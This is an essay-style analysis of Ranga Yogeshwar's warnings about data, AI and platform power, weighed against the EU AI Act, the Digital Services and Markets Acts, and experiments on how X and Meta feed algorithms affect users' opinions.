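The EU has since passed a law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, that addresses several of Yogeshwar's examples. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, justifies it partly on his grounds, stating that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. Since February 2025 the law has banned *social scoring*, which broadly means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. The ban does not cover ordinary credit scores, though a lender that turned people down because of their private messages might come closer to falling under it.

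The law classes credit scoring as "high-risk", which allows it but requires documentation, good data and human oversight, among other things. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. For AI in medical devices, which would cover some of the predictions of illness that worry Yogeshwar, the new date is 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk rules excessive, also criticises the delay in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, because the EU postponed the rules instead of improving them. Until December 2027, people refused credit will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and the two court rulings.

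The law comes closest to Yogeshwar's position in its rules on predicting crime. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use only a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit an offence. But the wording, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, stresses that the ban does not cover all crime forecasting. Police may still use software to predict where burglaries are likely, for example. The rules for high-risk AI in law enforcement, like those for credit, will not apply until December 2027.

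## How do platforms gain power over people, and what does he want done?

Yogeshwar compares Google and Facebook to the conquistadors, who took possession of America and killed its inhabitants. He told Carbajosa that the same cowboy mentality prevails in the digital age, except that companies now seize content. He described the internet as the Magna Carta of that age, something for everybody to use, but said he now saw only business in it. Carbajosa sums up Yogeshwar's book as a warning that we could become slaves to the digitisation of our own behaviour.

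The comparison is unfair in one respect, since people came to Google willingly, but it fits the order of events, because the companies established themselves before the rules came. It doesn't explain how firms that don't charge their users became so rich, or why people find them so hard to leave.

According to mgm technology partners' summary of his Hamburg speech, Yogeshwar said that whoever has the most or the best data will win, so single companies will grow very large. He also thinks that companies now compete for attention rather than with ideas, and that the news media have joined in by following clicks.

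### How a free service makes money

A platform earns its money by bringing together groups that need one another. *Plattformmacht* ("Platform Power"), a brochure from the Weizenbaum-Institut, a research institute in Berlin, says Google's search engine connects three such groups: users who want answers, website operators who want visitors and advertisers who want customers. The advertisers pay for users' attention, so the longer people stay, the more attention the platform can sell.

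Platforms normally keep their data and sell advertisers access to people. When somebody opens a page, software auctions the chance to show that person an advertisement, and advertisers' programs bid within a fraction of a second. Suppose a maker of cough drops earns €5 from each new customer. If one in 1,000 people who see its advertisement buys, each showing is worth half a cent. If the platform can pick out people who have a cold, and one in 50 of them buys, each showing is worth 10 cents. The platform can charge up to twenty times as much because it knows who is ill.

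An Amazon patent describes software that listens to a recording from the voice assistant Alexa, recognises a cold and starts an auction. Alexa then asks whether the user would like to order the winning brand of cough drops. The patent also covers signs of boredom, fear and sadness. Yogeshwar was probably thinking of patents like this one when he told an audience in Hamburg that Google and Amazon wanted to detect moods and quarrels in conversations. But companies don't use every method they patent, as the Weizenbaum-Institut points out.

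The auctions reward attention whether or not the content is true. *Bots, Fake News oder Parteiwerbung*, a talk by Zweig (2017), retells the story of young Macedonians who copied articles from right-wing American websites, gave them more inflammatory headlines and spread them on Facebook. They lived off the advertising on their pages and did not need to care who won the election. This is better evidence for Yogeshwar's complaint about clicks than the research he cited in Hamburg, which found that false news reaches 1,500 people six times faster than true news. That research measured how quickly stories spread, and people may pass on a surprising falsehood without help from a company.

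Size protects a platform from rivals. Ten people can form 45 pairs and twenty people 190, so a network that doubles its membership more than quadruples the possible contacts. Someone choosing between two otherwise equal messaging services will pick the larger, which makes it larger still. This arithmetic exaggerates the advantage, because most people only want to reach a few dozen others. But leaving is difficult because those few dozen would all have to move at the same time. Platforms can add other obstacles, for instance by making it hard to transfer photos, chats or playlists.

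Yogeshwar's rule that the best data wins explains only part of the platforms' power, because a rival network with equally good data would still not have the user's friends on it. The big companies also bought competitors, as Facebook did with Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and sometimes broke the law. In 2017 the EU fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above those of competitors. The Weizenbaum-Institut calculated that six American companies made up 84 per cent of the value of the world's fifty largest listed platform firms in June 2026, though its count includes the chipmaker Nvidia.

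In Hamburg, Yogeshwar also predicted that technologies such as blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, would increasingly replace intermediaries such as banks, notaries and publishers. Everyone would be a sender, and nobody "up there" would decide what the public gets to read. This prediction is hard to reconcile with his fear of Google. Its search engine has more readers than any publisher ever had, and it is also an intermediary, because it puts one page first and another on page nine.

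### Who programs whom?

Yogeshwar called the Hamburg speech "Man and machine: who is programming whom?" and asked the same question in lectures in Ankara and Istanbul. In the Goethe-Institut's *It affects us all*, an interviewer asked him whether it has a clear answer, and he didn't offer one. He wondered whether the interpreters who had translated his lecture would still have jobs in ten years, and then what makes humans special.

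As his examples suggest, a social network's software records which posts people linger over and shows them more of the same kind. Their reactions train the software, which changes what they see next and perhaps what they come to want. Nobody has to plan this result. An engineer may only have programmed the software to make visits longer.

The system rewards the reluctant jogger, who runs for the sake of his data, without changing his mind about running. Yogeshwar calls this a "dictatorship of behaviour" and treats it, like a feed that changes people's views, as a loss of autonomy. The jogger, however, knows what is happening to him and can vote for a party that would forbid it. People whose feed has slowly altered their views may think they formed those views themselves. They can't discover the influence by thinking about it, so researchers have to compare them with people who saw something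 else.

### Do platforms change what people think?

Early estimates of this influence were often far too high. Before the American election of 2016, the psychologist Robert Epstein warned that a search engine could sway 20 per cent of undecided voters by changing the order of its results, and he and a colleague had mentioned figures of up to 80 per cent. Zweig examined their data and found that the 80 per cent came from a statistical mistake, because they had run many tests without correcting for chance results. She put the real effect at 2 to 4 per cent. If one voter in ten is undecided and 3 per cent of those are swayed, three votes in every thousand change. Zweig thought that could still decide an election in the United States, though probably not in Germany.

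She also looked at a study that found more positive search results for Democratic candidates than for Republicans, an average of 7 against 5.9. The comparison included only three Democrats, and the difference disappeared without Bernie Sanders.

A tiny effect can matter if a platform is big enough. In an experiment with 61 million people, Facebook displayed a button that let users tell their friends they had voted. The researchers estimated that it produced about 60,000 extra votes, or roughly one for every thousand people. Zweig noted that outsiders could not check whether Facebook showed such buttons to everyone or only to one party's supporters. She thought deliberate manipulation by the companies unlikely, partly because she saw no sensible motive for it. That argument is weaker now that Elon Musk, who owns X (formerly Twitter), has publicly endorsed Donald Trump, as he did in July 2024,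 although having a motive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it.

Michael Latzer, a communications researcher in Zurich, is less worried than either of them. Yogeshwar fears that people who hear only from the like-minded will split society into islands. In Gull and Nickl's *Selling our data soul*, an interview for the University of Zurich, Latzer answers such fears by saying that echo chambers "aren't prisons", because people enter them voluntarily and can leave. Swiss respondents said conversations mattered most to them in forming a political opinion, followed by the government's voting pamphlet, and gave social media little weight. Latzer concludes that the time people spend on a medium doesn't show how important it is to them.

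He also mentions a finding that only 20 per cent of Swiss internet users knew that algorithms put together the Facebook news feed, while 40 per cent believed that a person did it. This weakens his case, because people who don't know how a feed is put together are poor judges of how it affects them.

Experiments avoid this problem. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with a chronological one. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching the algorithm off was the wrong test, because it might already have influenced users by then.

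The researchers recruited active X users in the United States in the summer of 2023, when people could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. The final sample was 4,965 participants. The table shows the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed on the same feed.

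| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

Chance could easily explain every number in the right-hand column, but probably not those in the left. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The result is probably lopsided because the algorithm showed people conservative activists, and some users followed those accounts and would have kept seeing them after switching back. This is close to what Yogeshwar means by his question, since users continued by choice what the software had started. However, people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may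 also react differently from the rest, which Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out.

Their data also complicate the idea that algorithms create echo chambers. Conservative posts made up 9.3 per cent of the political posts shown to Democrats in the algorithmic feed, but only 5.4 per cent in the chronological feed, which drew on accounts they had chosen themselves.

A feed can also change people's feelings without changing their habits. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that rearranged X feeds as people read them. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week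 moving flagged posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and adding more of them for others.

The participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with about three years of growing hostility between American parties, which makes a small shift sound large. Given the margin of error, the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could be anywhere from 0.15 degrees, which is close to nothing, to 4.06 degrees. The researchers found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they posted, liked or shared.

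In Meta's experiment, people's use fell but their opinions didn't change, while on X feelings shifted even though use stayed much the same. Companies know exactly how long people stay, but nobody can tell from that figure whether a feed is changing minds. "Programming" is too strong a word for shifts of a few points, though few newspaper editors could expect to change the views of several per cent of their readers on Ukraine in seven weeks.

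### What he wants done

Yogeshwar once called the internet a "midwife for a democratic world", and told Deutsche Telekom that people who can answer back online could also take on some responsibility. He also likes that somebody in Mumbai can look up the same things as somebody in Bayreuth. But he thinks the digital revolution will be democratic only if citizens help to shape it. Otherwise, it will incapacitate the democracy it was supposed to strengthen.

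He therefore starts with the citizens, who should leave their comfort zone and actively decide what they want. In Deutsche Telekom's *Ranga Yogeshwar on the opportunities and risks of digitization*, he criticises people who reflexively call a new technology good or bad, and says that a society should keep moving but ask what it likes about the technology. He wants this discussion to happen early. An interview in a computer science journal, Yogeshwar and Pagel (2019), is titled *Wir müssen fast synchron zur technischen Entwicklung eine Debatte haben* ("We must have a debate almost in step with technical development"). Otherwise, he told Deutsche Telekom, companies present everyone with a fait accompli before anybody has asked whether they want it.

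Yogeshwar told Carbajosa that most politicians don't understand what is happening, and that when he explains to them how Amazon will change city centres and close bookshops, they have never thought about it. He expects a learning process rather than a single law. Because morals change (fifty years ago people accepted that parents hit their children), he wants a procedure for continually questioning and adapting the rules. He already has one rule in mind, that a machine which phones a hairdresser must say it is a machine. The AI Act now contains a similar duty.

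It is hard to keep debate in step with technology. The British scholar David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that nobody knows a technology's effects while it is new, and that by the time they are clear, people depend on it. Nobody could have debated Facebook's news feed when the site opened in 2004, because the company didn't introduce the feed until 2006. Yogeshwar also expects societies to stop using technologies they don't fully understand. Taken literally, that would rule out the voice software for Parkinson's disease that he admires.

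His call for active citizens is easier to put into practice. In 2025 the University of Tübingen, with the federal and state governments, invited 50 randomly chosen people to study artificial intelligence over several meetings and then give recommendations to Baden-Württemberg's science minister. The Weizenbaum-Institut, which describes the project, concedes that such assemblies reach few people and seldom decide anything.

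### Did he change his mind in 2024?

Yogeshwar sounded more cheerful once chatbots had become common. *We Will Start to Organize our Everyday Lives More Effectively Using AI* (2024) is an interview with him in NIM Insights, the magazine of a German market research institute. He had just spoken at the institute's conference on AI in marketing. He describes photographing a broken heating pump and asking an AI what is wrong with it. He says people will soon ask an assistant which washing machine to buy instead of searching on Google, and that this could reduce Google's advertising income.

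Yogeshwar wants an assistant that recommends products to be credible and neutral. He will "fire" it if his friends turn out to have bought a better or cheaper washing machine, and he can imagine people paying for one that serves only them. This market solution works for washing machines because buyers can compare their purchases afterwards, but someone who asks which party to vote for can't check the answer that way. An assistant that names one product also gives buyers less to compare than a page of links does.

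Yogeshwar predicted in the same interview that the time of the monopolists was ending, but then said that only the largest companies could afford to train big language models, which makes his prediction less likely to come true. Google, for example, has built its Gemini model into its search engine and office software, so it can bring its existing users to the model.

His principles are mostly the same. He still asks for "reflective progress", guardrails and humans who can pull the plug. But in 2018 he told Carbajosa that the data were the problem, whereas he now calls AI neutral in principle and dangerous in the wrong hands. He also says approvingly that AI agents may help us so subtly "that we don't even realize it", though a few years earlier he warned against influence that people fail to notice. His question about who programs whom applies more strongly to an assistant that manages someone's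 diary and purchases than to any search engine, yet he doesn't raise it here.

### European law and Daum's objection

The EU has since adopted some of what Yogeshwar asked for. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and fundamental rights, and give approved researchers access to data. Platforms that remove a post must tell the user why and offer a way to complain. They must also explain the main criteria by which they rank content, which partly meets his 2018 demand for algorithms to be disclosed. Latzer thinks full disclosure would backfire, because anyone who knew exactly how a search engine worked could push their own page to the top. He prefers something like the label on a bottle of Coke, which lists the ingredients but not the recipe, and the law is closer to that.

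The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The experiment on X suggests that this may help less than hoped, since people who switched the algorithm off kept the opinions they had.

A second law, the Digital Markets Act, deals with market power. It bars the biggest platforms from ranking their own services above competitors' and from combining personal data from different services without consent. If a company keeps breaking the rules, the European Commission can, as a last resort, order it to sell part of its business. Yogeshwar wanted to go further and break up Google and Amazon for being too big, but size alone does not violate the law.

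His complaint that regulation is slow still holds. The duties in the Digital Services Act have applied since 2024, twenty years after Facebook was founded, and the Commission is still working out how to interpret and enforce them. The Weizenbaum-Institut sees a particular weakness in vague terms such as "risk to fundamental rights", which the platforms get to interpret first. A precise rule can work much better, because compliance is easy to check. In 2022 the EU required manufacturers to use the USB-C charging socket, and Apple had to give up its own connector, for which it had charged accessory makers a licence fee.

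In *Teil des Problems* ("Part of the Problem"), an article in the left-wing newspaper *junge Welt*, Daum (2026) attacks an assumption that Yogeshwar shares with much of this debate. He argues that privacy grew out of the property owner's right to keep the state out of his house. Data protection, in his view, extends this idea to the internet and turns people into isolated owners who insist that "my data belong to me". Owners can trade what they own, so the law ends up regulating the data business rather than challenging it. The article summarises a book whose subtitle calls for a "collective data policy" instead.

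The objection does count against Yogeshwar's complaint that nobody has ever put a price on our data. A fair payment would not settle the matter, because one person's data can help reveal a stranger's illness, as with the Parkinson's software, and the data's owner cannot consent for that stranger. But European data protection is more than a property right. CK, the Austrian customer who wanted to know why she had been judged a bad risk, relied on a right to an explanation, which no company can buy from her.

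Somebody also has to exercise collective control. If the state does, it would hold the same profiles that Yogeshwar fears in the hands of a dictatorship. Smaller groups can manage without the state. The bicycle couriers of CROW in Berlin, for example, jointly own and run the platform that assigns their deliveries. But it would be hard for the billions of people who use a search engine to meet and vote on how to use their data, as couriers in one city can.
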